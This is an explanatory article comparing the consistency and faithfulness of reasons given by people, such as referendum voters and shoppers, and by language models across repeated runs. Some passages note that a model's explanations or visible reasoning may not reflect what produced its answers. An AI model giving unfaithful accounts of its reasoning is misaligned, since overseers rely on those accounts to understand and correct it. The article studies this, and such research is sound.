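# Consistency of stated reasons in people and language models

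## What a stated reason is and how its consistency can be tested

A stated reason is what a person or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) says when asked why they chose, judged or acted as they did. Psychologists have long studied whether people give the same reasons when asked twice, and whether those reasons are true. Researchers now study both questions in language models too, partly because the people who oversee these systems read the explanations to find out why a model did something.

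After Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, a voter gave several reasons for their vote in a survey: women's right to healthcare, choice and bodily autonomy, and a cousin who was diagnosed with cancer while pregnant, could not travel, and died at 40. In a later survey, the voter again named healthcare, choice and autonomy, but left out the cousin and added the separation of church and state. Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) print the two answers side by side in *Misremembering Motives* as a case of new reasons replacing old ones.

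Language models can also give different reasons for the same verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had models judge short workplace texts, for example by deciding whether an employee's "career vision statement" was action-oriented. Over repeated runs on the same text, the verdict hardly ever changed, but the evidence given for it did. A model might cite the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. When asked whether a text kept within a word limit, a model could count 185 words in one run and 192 in another.

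In both cases, part of the answer stayed the same and part of it changed. The pairs alone don't establish that the reasons were made up, though they may have been.

### Considerations, causes and statements

*Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (Sandis, 2015) describes a Professor Moody who believes he grades essays purely on merit, though his grades vary with his mood. In a bad mood, he finds an essay's reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian and marks the essay down. On another day he might have found it imaginative. The consideration he acted on is that the reference was pedestrian, and his mood is a cause that explains why it struck him that way. His stated reason is what he tells the student who comes to complain, which may be that consideration or something more tactful. Sandis objects to calling the mood Moody's "real reason" because this treats it as competing with Moody's own account,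 when both can be true.

Confabulation is sincerely explaining a choice with a reason that did not produce it. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer brought it up.

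Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from a general theory of what makes someone like a thing, which would include a fine knit but not a place on a table. Another of their studies supports this rather well. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's filthy crib and some without it. The description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it probably didn't arrive at their answer by looking inward.

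The stocking study is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Sandis objects, more basically, that position could have made the last pair seem smoother, and the shopper could then have chosen it for that reason. The shopper's stated reason would then be correct, even though the pair was not actually smoother. The experiment can't show whether shoppers thought the pair was smoother before they chose it or only when asked why, because the interviewers asked only after the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the study mistake what introspection is supposed to reach.

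With a language model, an experimenter can look for causes more directly by running the same input many times and then changing one detail. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with a mistake made by Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model was given code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), which returns a whole number from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This showed that the names had caused the mistake, without relying on the model's own explanation.

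### Repetition, rewording and prediction

Research on stated reasons relies on three tests.

Repetition means asking the same question again, either by retesting a person on a later occasion or by resampling a model, which means running the same prompt again with no record of the earlier answer. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a typical set-up, in which a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times, each time from a blank start. The answers were then scored for similarity in meaning across all 28 pairs of runs, with 1 as a perfect match. Factual questions, such as the paper's publication details, scored 0.921. The average over all questions was 0.664, and explanatory questions varied more than factual ones. Some of that variation is expected, since there are more good ways to explain something than to cite it.

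Rewording a question means changing how it is asked while keeping its substance. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) states the standard for models that an explanation should stay stable when only the framing changes and the model's functional state does not. With people, a researcher might offer an empty text box on one occasion and a list of reasons to tick on another. The test depends on both versions asking the same thing. This is harder to ensure with models because they react to differences that a human reader would barely notice. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that deleting a comma can change a model's output. Researchers therefore need to repeat the question unchanged first, because rewording it shows an effect of wording only if the reasons shift by more than they do when the wording stays the same.

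Prediction means checking whether a stated reason also fits another case. Suppose a model judges that one patient has heart disease and that a second patient, who differs only in age, does not. Age evidently affected the judgment, so an explanation of the first verdict that omits it would mislead anyone who relied on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an explanation improves an observer's guesses about the model's answer to a related question. The same idea applies to a model's general descriptions of itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) argues that a model's statement that it refuses requests involving discrimination is meaningful only if it predicts what the model does with such a request. For the Irish voter, one might check whether someone who cites the separation of church and state also favours it in schools.

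Repetition and rewording compare one statement with another, while prediction compares a statement with conduct, so it can sometimes expose a false reason that someone gives consistently. Prediction can still fail when the stated reason and the true cause usually occur together. If a manager says he hires for experience but actually favors older applicants, he will seem honest until an experienced young person applies.

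### Why consistency is not accuracy

A friend might ask a man why he resigned from his job, once in spring and again in autumn. His answers can match or differ, and in either case the reasons he gives can be true or false.

| | The reasons he gives did move him | The reasons he gives did not move him |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer both times** | He left over the pay, and says so in spring and autumn. | He left because a rival got the promotion. Both times he says it was the commute. |
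| **Different answers** | The pay, the commute and the hours were each enough to make him leave. He mentions the pay in spring and the commute in autumn. | He left because a rival got the promotion. He blames the commute in spring and the hours in autumn. |

The friend can tell whether the answers match, but not whether they are true. The man with the fixed false story would score perfectly on a retest, while the man with three sufficient reasons would score badly even though he was telling the truth, so long as he didn't present each reason as the only one. Murphy and colleagues note the same limit in their own data. They measured whether voters' reports agreed over time, but even the first report may already have been wrong because it came after the result was known.

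Inconsistency proves an error when the two reasons cannot both be true. A text cannot contain both 185 words and 192, so at least one of the counts that Shergadwala's models gave was false. But a text can contain both "transform" and "lead", and both words can be good evidence that it is action-oriented. A tally that treats the two pairs as equally inconsistent misses the important difference that only the first pair proves an error.

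### How a language model produces an answer and a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If s is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is

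p = exp(s/T) ÷ (the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens).

If a model is choosing between only two words, "transform" with a score of 2.0 and "lead" with a score of 1.5, it picks "transform" about 62% of the time at a temperature of 1. That rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 56% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking "transform" approaches 100%. A single draw can affect the rest of the answer, because each word the model writes depends on the words before it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that this is why the same set-up can follow different lines of reasoning to different answers.

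Models often give varying answers even at temperature 0, a setting that should prevent this. Shergadwala's models ran at temperature 0, as did those in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which were tested on 500 hard legal disputes, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs in 10.6% of the disputes, and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. Those models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the likely mechanism is general. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order, or on a different server, can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer this only as a possible explanation, since the companies do not disclose how they run their models. A legal expert who read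 pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how much weight each argument received.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Each resample starts with only the prompt in that window, so the model, unlike a person in a retest, cannot remember its previous reason and repeat it to seem consistent.

The order of the reason and the answer also matters, because an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The answer is already in the context when the model starts to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no access to the process that produced the answer and generates an explanation just as it generates any other text. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behavior better than explanations from other models did, even stronger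 ones, which suggests that the model has some knowledge of itself.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often called chain of thought, can influence the answer because it is part of the text from which the model computes it. But it may not. In an example from *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), a model answering a science question about a star wrote that the star had exhausted its hydrogen and become cooler. When the experimenters changed this reasoning to say that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, the model's answer stayed the same.

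A model can also change its answer while its reasoning stays nearly the same. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. One called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this under one set of instructions and rejected it under another, after reciting the same three facts about him each time. Eight models produced 71 such pairs of opposite answers. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs where the answer stayed the same (0.817), compared with about 0.14 for unrelated questions. The sample is small, and because the instructions differed, it is evidence about rewording, not resampling. Some models also write internal "thinking" before the reply that the user sees. In that text, the differences between opposite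 answers were larger, mainly in Google's Gemini, so the visible reasoning may omit hesitation that the thinking text preserves.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles the reasoning they would offer, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Someone asked why Gemma got the range of randomNum wrong might suggest that it made an arithmetic mistake, which is plausible but not faithful, because it omits the misleading names. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of confabulation amounts to the claim that people also give plausible causes, and are right when those happen to be the true ones. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) lists consistency as a separate property from both. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown and because, as Herrewijnen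 and colleagues stress, a single run is poor evidence when the next may give a different explanation.

Philosophers care about consistency because they expect an agent that acts for reasons to respond to them in a pattern. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help an injured stranger should do the same for another injured stranger, and should keep the promise when nobody is hurt. If an agent's behavior does not fit the pattern its stated reasons imply, it is doubtful that the agent acted for those reasons.

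## How two statements of reasons are compared

Researchers sort reasons into categories before comparing them, because people can reword a reason without changing it. The Irish voter who left the cousin out of the second survey answer also turned "Women's right to healthcare, choice and bodily autonomy" into a list that started with bodily autonomy and freedom of choice. A reader sees the same reasons in both versions, but a program that matched the words would find a change in nearly every phrase. The result of sorting by category depends on how researchers define the categories and what they count as a change.

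### From free text to reason categories

Murphy and colleagues built their categories from the survey answers. One researcher read 200 of the 1,630 responses to the first survey and drafted a scheme, a second tried it on 200 more, and the two revised it together until they had 30 categories. They put reasons in separate categories if the motives differed. For example, choice and bodily autonomy is separate from protecting the mother's life or health, since someone might want abortion allowed only when a pregnancy is dangerous. A coarser scheme might merge the two, and a voter who switched from one to the other would then look consistent.

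Two coders then classify the same answers independently. If they often disagree, an apparent change in a voter's reasons may only be a difference between coders. The percentage of answers on which they agree is a poor check. Suppose each coder ticks a rare reason in 5% of answers, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 90% of answers, nearly always because neither ticked it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

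κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether a sentence followed from a photo's caption, contradicted it or did neither, and then judge the same sentence against the photo itself. People explained their judgment each time. One researcher sorted 850 pairs of explanations by whether the judgment and the reason had changed, and a second sorted 101 of them. The two agreed on 89.1%, but kappa was only 0.74, which implies that chance would have produced about 58% agreement. In 391 pairs, the judgment stayed the same and the explanations were clear enough to compare. The reason had changed in 157 of those (40%),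 which the judgments alone would not have shown. Because the evidence also changed, from a caption to a photo, the 40% does not estimate how often reasons change when people repeat the same task.

Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that Cohen's kappa also assumes each item belongs in exactly one category. But a voter's answer can contain several reasons. One common solution is to calculate a separate kappa for each category, coded as present or absent. Murphy and colleagues did this and got an average kappa of 0.97, with a low of 0.81. When their coders instead judged how consistent two whole answers were, the kappas were between 0.71 and 0.83. Coders evidently find it easier to spot a reason than to judge a change, which is an argument for calculating consistency from the categories.

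### One pair of answers, several scores

Murphy and colleagues' coders found three reasons in each of the Irish voter's answers. Both answers gave choice and bodily autonomy (A) and the mother's life or health (B). The first also gave a friend's experience (C), which is how the coders classified the mention of a cousin, and the second gave making an anti-church statement (D). The first answer is therefore {A, B, C} and the second {A, B, D}.

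If the second statement drops reason C and adds reason D, the simplest measure counts one omission and one addition. The counts add up over several surveys, so a reason that disappears and later returns contributes one omission and one addition.

Murphy and colleagues also gave each pair of answers one of five codes: entirely consistent, some reasons forgotten, some reasons added, some new reasons substituted for old ones, or entirely different. The Irish voter's pair counts as substitution, as would a pair in which nine of ten reasons were replaced, so this code is easy to understand but doesn't show how much an answer changed. "Forgotten" is a guess about the cause, because people may remember a reason but not bother to type it.

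Moons and Vandervieren describe proportional overlap, which divides the number of reasons found in both answers by the number found in at least one. For the Irish voter this is 2/4, or 0.5. Another option is to count how many of the 30 categories are either present in both answers or absent from both. This gives 28, or 93%, but 26 of those are reasons the voter never mentioned.

Some measures also take order into account. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use software to list the main factors behind a model's predictions. Of these, 21 said two explanations disagreed if their top factors differed, and 18 said they disagreed if the order differed. Nineteen also considered direction, meaning whether a factor counts for or against a prediction. For example, one explanation might give a bankruptcy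 as a reason for denying a loan, and another might give it as a reason against. Putting both reasons in a category labelled "bankruptcy" would hide that contradiction.

Suppose a second voter ranks the same three reasons A-B-C the first time and B-A-C the second. The table shows these two rankings next to the Irish voter's two statements, whose reasons are treated as ranked.

| Measure | A-B-C, then A-B-D | A-B-C, then B-A-C |
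|---|---|---|
| Omissions and additions | One of each | None |
| Five-way code | New reasons substituted for old | Entirely consistent |
| Shared reasons ÷ all reasons named | 2/4 | 3/3 |
| Shared reasons ÷ length of the list | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Positions that changed | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When reasons are compared by position, a voter who only swapped two reasons looks less consistent than one who replaced a reason. That makes sense only if the voters meant the order as a ranking. Murphy and colleagues ignored order, even when a voter's "main" and "other" reasons switched places.

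### How much of the change is wording

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) measured how much a model's reasons seem to vary just because it words them differently. They had models either match clients with financial advisors or rate the risk of prompts that people might send to a chatbot, then rank the three factors that had most influenced their decision. The team compared 13 formats for this ranking request. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, while the thirteenth made it choose from a fixed list of 18 client details for the advisor task or eight kinds of risk for the prompts.

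The team measured positional instability, the share of the three positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. It was lower with the fixed list than with an otherwise matching free-text format, falling from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task. In the advisor task, an average of about 2.8 of the three positions changed with free text and about 0.7 with the fixed list.

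So roughly three-quarters of the apparent instability disappeared. Pawar and colleagues attribute the drop to paraphrase, since fixed names stop a reworded factor from counting as a new one. Paraphrase probably explains most of the drop, but a list also restricts what a model can cite. A model writing freely might mention how well an advisor's specialty suits the client's age, which isn't on the list of client details. Three-quarters is therefore an upper limit on the share due to wording. The remaining quarter isn't all new reasons either, because a model that gives the same three factors in a different order also scores as unstable.

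### Comparing reasons by machine

Most studies of models collect too many explanations for people to code by hand. A common shortcut is to compare the explanations' embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. The scores for DeepSeek's eight runs in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* are cosine similarities.

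Embeddings detect shared topics well but contradictions poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence stating that extra funding "may be available" for a university grants program with one stating that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to embedding models learning what words mean from the words around them, which places "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" close together. If a language model gives a client's age as its reason in one run and denies in the next that age mattered, the two explanations could easily score as nearly identical.

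Entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two statements mean the same if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way of grouping a model's outputs on this basis. A program adds each new output to an existing group if it finds that they entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. The program sometimes makes mistakes, such as merging statements that are not quite equivalent. When *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings of answers with a human rater's, entailment and embeddings did about equally well. The weakness of embeddings may therefore matter little unless two texts contradict each other.

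Strict grouping also cannot record a partial match. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes graded alternatives, which can register that two statements are related without being equivalent. The score depends on how the grading combines the two directions of entailment. For example, "he left over the pay and the commute" entails "he left over the pay", but not the other way round. If a program gives these two directions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, taking the lower one gives a score of 0.05, almost a complete mismatch, while averaging them gives 0.5.

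*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses the lower figure. Wang and colleagues took medical exam questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered the same way eight times out of eight, and measured whether the eight explanations supported one another. They compared only the concluding claims, partly because full explanations share so much vocabulary that a common topic can mask a logical disagreement. On one set of questions, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. They expected the explanations for wrong answers to disagree with one another, since a model without the relevant knowledge would have to make up a new justification each time. But the consistency score separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, at 0.587 on one set of questions and 0.613 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Either wrong answers often come with fairly consistent reasons,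 or the score is too crude to detect the disagreement.

Reasons for different answers ought to differ, so it is sensible to compare only runs that gave the same answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability score that does this and needs no answer key. If 12 of 16 samples reached the most common answer, the program would compare those 12 in all 66 possible pairs and ignore the other four. It splits each explanation into claims, lines them up in order, and measures the distance between matched claims by averaging entailment in the two directions. A claim with no match gets the maximum distance. Stability is 1 minus the average distance between explanations. Shukla and colleagues have planned tests on mathematics problems but have no results yet, and they acknowledge that two different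 valid proofs would count as instability. The same precaution applies to people, since a voter who reports a different vote the second time should give different reasons.

### The stranger baseline

Two people can give the same reason just because it is popular. If 80% of a group cites a reason, two members picked at random will both cite it in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). In another 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), neither will cite it, so they will agree about it in 68% of cases.

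Now suppose a researcher retests the whole group and finds that 72% cite the reason both times, 12% never cite it, and the rest cite it once. People agree with their earlier selves in 84% of cases, compared with 68% for strangers. The kappa formula gives (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so people are only halfway from the level of strangers to perfect consistency. The score depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one in which each observer tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same data would score 0.68.

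A repeated reason is much more informative when the reason is rare. In Murphy and colleagues' first two surveys, 74% and then 82% of Yes voters cited choice or bodily autonomy, so if one Yes voter were picked at random from each survey, both would have cited it about 61% of the time. The anti-church reason was cited by 7% and then 9%, so both would have cited it less than 1% of the time. A voter who repeats that reason is probably reporting something personal.

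When answers contain many reasons, it is easier to estimate the baseline by shuffling. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* did this for parents and children, pairing each child with a random mother and father in 1,000 reshuffled data sets. The shuffling kept daughters with parents of daughters and sons with parents of sons, so that interests typical of a gender would not be counted as family resemblance. For voters, one could pair each person's first answer with the second answer of someone else who voted the same way. Correcting for the baseline can make a substantial difference. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, the average correlation between people's descriptions of themselves and someone else's descriptions of them fell from 0.57 to 0.41 once the researchers removed what was typical of everyone.

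Studies of models often don't correct for how similar unrelated sentences score. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses BERTScore, another measure of text similarity, to measure how stable reasoning is over three runs, but omits the optional rescaling that would make this correction. Part of any high score it reports may therefore reflect only what any two English texts have in common.

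The closest equivalent of a stranger for a model is a different model given the same prompt. In Pawar and colleagues' data, the top-three lists of different models overlapped by an average of 0.676 in the advisor task and 0.729 in the risk task. A model whose own lists overlapped by 0.75 would be hardly more consistent with itself than with other models. But these baselines are probably too high. Four of the eight "models" were closely related, since they were all GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. Also, each risky prompt contained only three or four risks, so any two lists of three had to share at least two.

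### What a fair comparison holds equal

Murphy and colleagues had Irish voters type their reasons into an empty box, while Pawar and colleagues had models pick theirs from a list. If the models were more consistent, the list alone might explain the difference. People and models have to answer in the same format, especially since the Irish voters ticked far more reasons on a list than they had written unprompted.

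The number of reasons has to match too. Pawar and colleagues required exactly three, so dropping one meant adding another, whereas the voters could leave a reason out without replacing it. A fixed number also makes anyone with a single reason pad the answer, and the padding is likely to vary more than the reason itself.

A shared codebook is necessary but doesn't make up for asking people and models different questions. *HEART* (2026) applied one codebook to people's and models' reasons for preferring one of two replies to someone in distress. When both preferred the same reply, they mentioned or left out the same themes 68% of the time. But the people wrote freely, while the models followed a scoring guide that the people never saw. The 68% also includes themes that neither side mentioned, so it would probably rise if the codebook had more rare themes.

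Each score needs its own baseline, which is the overlap between two different respondents, calculated in the same way. Suppose a voter and a model are each asked twice, and both show an overlap of 0.8 between their two answers. If two random voters overlap by 0.3 and two different models overlap by 0.7, the voter's score is 71% of the way from the baseline to perfect consistency, while the model's is only 33%.

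## What happens when people are asked for their reasons again

When researchers ask people a second time why they made a decision, most repeat part of their first answer and change the rest, whether the decision was trivial or important.

### How much the answers change

In 2002 the rapper Eminem faced a copyright lawsuit over a song on *The Marshall Mathers LP*. His lawyers surveyed buyers of the album, found that fewer than 1% had bought it for that song, and argued that the song had added little to its sales. As Murphy and colleagues recount, Kaasa, Morris and Loftus (2011) then tested whether people give such reasons consistently. They asked people to name the last CD they had bought and list their reasons for buying it, and later asked the same people again. At the six-month follow-up, 21% gave entirely consistent reasons, 30% had dropped some, and 49% included new ones. The last group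 includes both people who kept every reason and added one and people who gave entirely new reasons.

Murphy and colleagues used the same method for a more important decision. They surveyed 601 people, 542 Yes voters and 59 No voters, one week after the Irish abortion referendum and again after three, six and twelve months. Each time, they asked people for the main reasons for their vote and then for any others, with an empty box for each. They wrote the questions in the past tense to find out what had motivated people when they voted.

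Fewer than 30% of the follow-up answers fully matched the first one. Only 11% of voters fully matched their first answer in all three follow-ups, and 4% never repeated any reason from it. Most voters (83%) repeated at least one of their original reasons every time. If each follow-up had an independent 30% chance of matching, only about 3% of voters would have matched all three times, so some people must be more consistent than others. Some of the more consistent voters may have had only one reason, and a popular one.

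The counts of omissions and additions show how quickly the answers changed. The last column compares the omissions with the number of reasons people gave in the earlier survey, which was always a little under two.

| Surveys compared | Omissions per person | Additions per person | Share of earlier reasons omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week and three months | 0.92 | 0.73 | About half |
| Three and six months | 0.60 | 0.70 | About a third |
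| Six and twelve months | 0.75 | 0.53 | About two-fifths |

Over the whole year, people averaged 4.2 changes, with a range from 0 to 15.

### Why the group looks steadier than its members

The group results showed hardly any of these individual changes. Yes voters' three most common reasons were the same in the first three surveys: choice or bodily autonomy, the mother's life or health, and compassion. At twelve months, the argument that abortions were happening anyway overtook compassion, by 9% to 8%. Among No voters, the value of human life came first and the legal rights of the unborn second in all four surveys. Murphy and colleagues point out that the leading reasons may have kept their places only because they were so far ahead. Individual changes also cancel out when one voter drops a reason and another picks it up.

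The published percentages suggest that if two voters were picked at random from the same side, one's answer at one week and the other's at three months would have about 0.7 reasons in common on average. A voter's own two answers had about 1.0 in common on average, out of the 1.9 reasons given the first time. The overlap between a voter's own answers was therefore only about a quarter of the way from the overlap expected between strangers to full repetition.

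The difference is surprisingly small, but the referendum was an unusual case. Most of the 0.7 comes from choice or bodily autonomy, which a large majority of Yes voters cited every time. A decision with no dominant reason would have a lower baseline, and might show a larger difference between how closely people match their own earlier reasons and how closely they match other people's.

### What a list of reasons does to the answer

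At twelve months, after filling in the empty boxes, the voters saw a list of all 30 reason categories in random order and ticked those that applied to them. Only 8% of Yes voters had written about compassion in those boxes, but 90% ticked it. On average, Yes voters had written 1.7 reasons and ticked 7.7. Only 2% of No voters had written about the violence or cruelty of abortion in that survey, but 60% ticked it.

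People may have held these reasons all along without bothering to write them down, or they may have found the reasons plausible only when they saw them. Murphy and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Of the 261 people who ticked "The issue doesn't belong in the constitution", 195 had not mentioned it in any of the four surveys, though they were asked each time for any other reasons, so it probably hadn't mattered much to most of them. The wording may have contributed too. For the boxes, people were asked what their reasons *were*, but for the list they were asked to tick the reasons that *apply*, so a tick could mean only that they agreed with the argument now.

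People also omitted earlier reasons when shown a list, which is harder to blame on laziness. Of the 1,147 reasons they had given in the first survey, they left 196 (17%) unticked a year later. One voter first wrote that the main reason was "To give women a choice", then ticked five reasons that did not include choice. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people had really forgotten such reasons.

The 17% needs a baseline as well, because some boxes attracted nearly everyone.

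| Reason | Yes voters who wrote it at twelve months | Yes voters who ticked it | Ticked it, among all who wrote it in the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 8% | 90% | 96% |
| Choice or bodily autonomy | 85% | 87% | 90% |
| Personal experience | 6% | 21% | 85% |
| A friend's experience | 5% | 36% | 78% |
| Making an anti-church statement | 6% | 14% | 36% |

People who had originally written about compassion or choice were about as likely to tick that reason as Yes voters in general. But people who had originally cited personal experience were four times as likely to tick it, presumably because an abortion or a miscarriage is hard to forget and people can't get that reason from anyone else. Across the twelve most common Yes reasons, people left about 16% of their own original reasons unticked, compared with about 28% if a random Yes voter had answered in their place.

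The missing ticks in the anti-church row may reflect the label's wording more than people's memory. One 20-year-old had written of wanting to reduce the church's power and make Ireland more secular, but then did not tick "Making an anti-church statement". Someone can want a secular state without wanting to make a statement against the church. Murphy and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch and doubt that it explains most of the missing ticks. They are probably right, since a fifth of the people who originally gave plainly worded reasons such as healthcare did not tick them either.

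### Forgetting or reconstruction

The voters' answers at twelve months matched the first survey about as well as their answers at three months did. The last gap between surveys was the longest, but no more answers changed during it than during the one before. If people stored their reasons at the time and gradually lost them, later answers should match the first one less and less. Studies of how people remember dramatic public events, by contrast, do find steep early forgetting, which levels off after about a year.

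Simple forgetting also can't explain why voters gave new reasons at six months. They added almost as many reasons as they omitted.

Some of the reasons people add when asked again may be ones they had before but couldn't recall. Koriat (2000) stresses that people have far more in memory than they can recall at any one moment, which is why someone can forget an acquaintance's name today and remember it tomorrow. He describes a 1967 experiment by Endel Tulving in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall them three times. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. If people can forget and then remember a word within one sitting, a reason's absence from one survey is poor evidence that they have permanently forgotten it.

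Lawyers often treat a detail that a witness mentions only later as a sign of unreliability. Stanley and Benjamin (2016) tested that assumption in *That's not what you said the first time*, using material with known correct answers. Items that people first produced on a second test were correct 72% of the time in one experiment and 69% in another, compared with 91% and 87% for items they recalled consistently. People's reasons for a vote can't be checked this way, so the figures don't apply to them. But the results do show that it would be rash to assume every added reason is invented.

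The other possibility is that people reconstruct their reasons. They may remember what they did, ask themselves what would have led them to do it, and answer from what they believe now. A man told *The Irish Times* that he had voted for Brexit partly because a terrorist attack at an Ariana Grande concert in Manchester had made him worry about immigration. The attack happened almost a year after the referendum, so it can't have influenced his vote, though he may well have been worried about immigration at the time.

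If people reconstruct their past reasons, those whose opinions have changed most should also give the most altered reasons. Murphy and colleagues propose this as a test for future work, since they asked only about past motives, not current ones. In their data, the changes over time don't look like ordinary forgetting. This gives some support to reconstruction, but carelessness and chance would also produce a fairly flat line. People wrote an average of 34 words in the first survey and 22 to 24 in the later ones, so some omissions must come from shorter answers.

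### Whether important decisions produce steadier reasons

People were at most slightly more consistent about why they voted on abortion than about why they bought a CD. For the CD, 21% were entirely consistent, compared with somewhat under 30% for the vote. This gap may have nothing to do with how important the decision was, because it is easy to match an earlier answer when most people on the same side give the same leading reason.

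Comparing voters with one another gives no sign of an effect either. Murphy and colleagues asked people how important the referendum was to them, how closely they followed news about it, how much they discussed it and how much the law affected their lives. None of these predicted how much a person's reasons changed, and together with age and a vocabulary score they accounted for only about 3% of the variation. But Yes voters rated the importance of the referendum at 7.9 out of 9 on average, so there were few indifferent voters to compare with the committed ones.

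Choosing a college matters more to most people than buying an album, and it usually involves some deliberation. Galotti (1995), as summarised by Murphy and colleagues, asked students to recall the criteria they had used to choose theirs. What the students now thought they should have considered influenced what they remembered. High stakes evidently don't prevent people from reconstructing their reasons, and may even encourage it, because people have more interest in believing that they made a major decision sensibly.

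Whether someone deliberated may matter more than the stakes. In an exit poll for the Irish referendum, 75% said they had always known how they would vote, and only 12% said they had decided during the campaign. A voter who never weighed the question has no moment of decision to remember. Asking them for reasons is closer to asking why they hold an opinion, which they can answer only by thinking of arguments on the spot.

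### Answers made from whatever comes to mind

The leading account of how people do this comes from research on opinion polls. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) starts from the fact that people often change their answers to political questions. When interviewers asked Americans the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

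Zaller and Feldman explain this with three assumptions. Most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which Zaller and Feldman call considerations. When people are asked a question, they average the considerations they have in mind at that moment. Which considerations come to mind is partly random, but people are more likely to think of recent ones.

The best illustration is a teacher interviewed twice in 1987. In May, the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher seemed certain both times. This was typical in that contradictions between interviews predicted whether someone would change sides, while contradictions within an interview hardly did.

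Another respondent opposed government job guarantees in both interviews, so a poll would have recorded him as perfectly consistent. But coders found only one consideration that he raised both times, which was that the idea was un-American. He also worried about the needy in the first interview, and talked about taxes, the work ethic and equal opportunity in the second.

Random recall can produce both patterns. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour more spending. If they answer based on the first one that comes to mind, they will favour more spending 80% of the time and give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time. If they think of three considerations and go with the majority, those figures rise to about 90% and 81%. So people who think of more considerations should be more consistent, and Zaller and Feldman cite later studies in which politically informed people gave more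 consistent answers.

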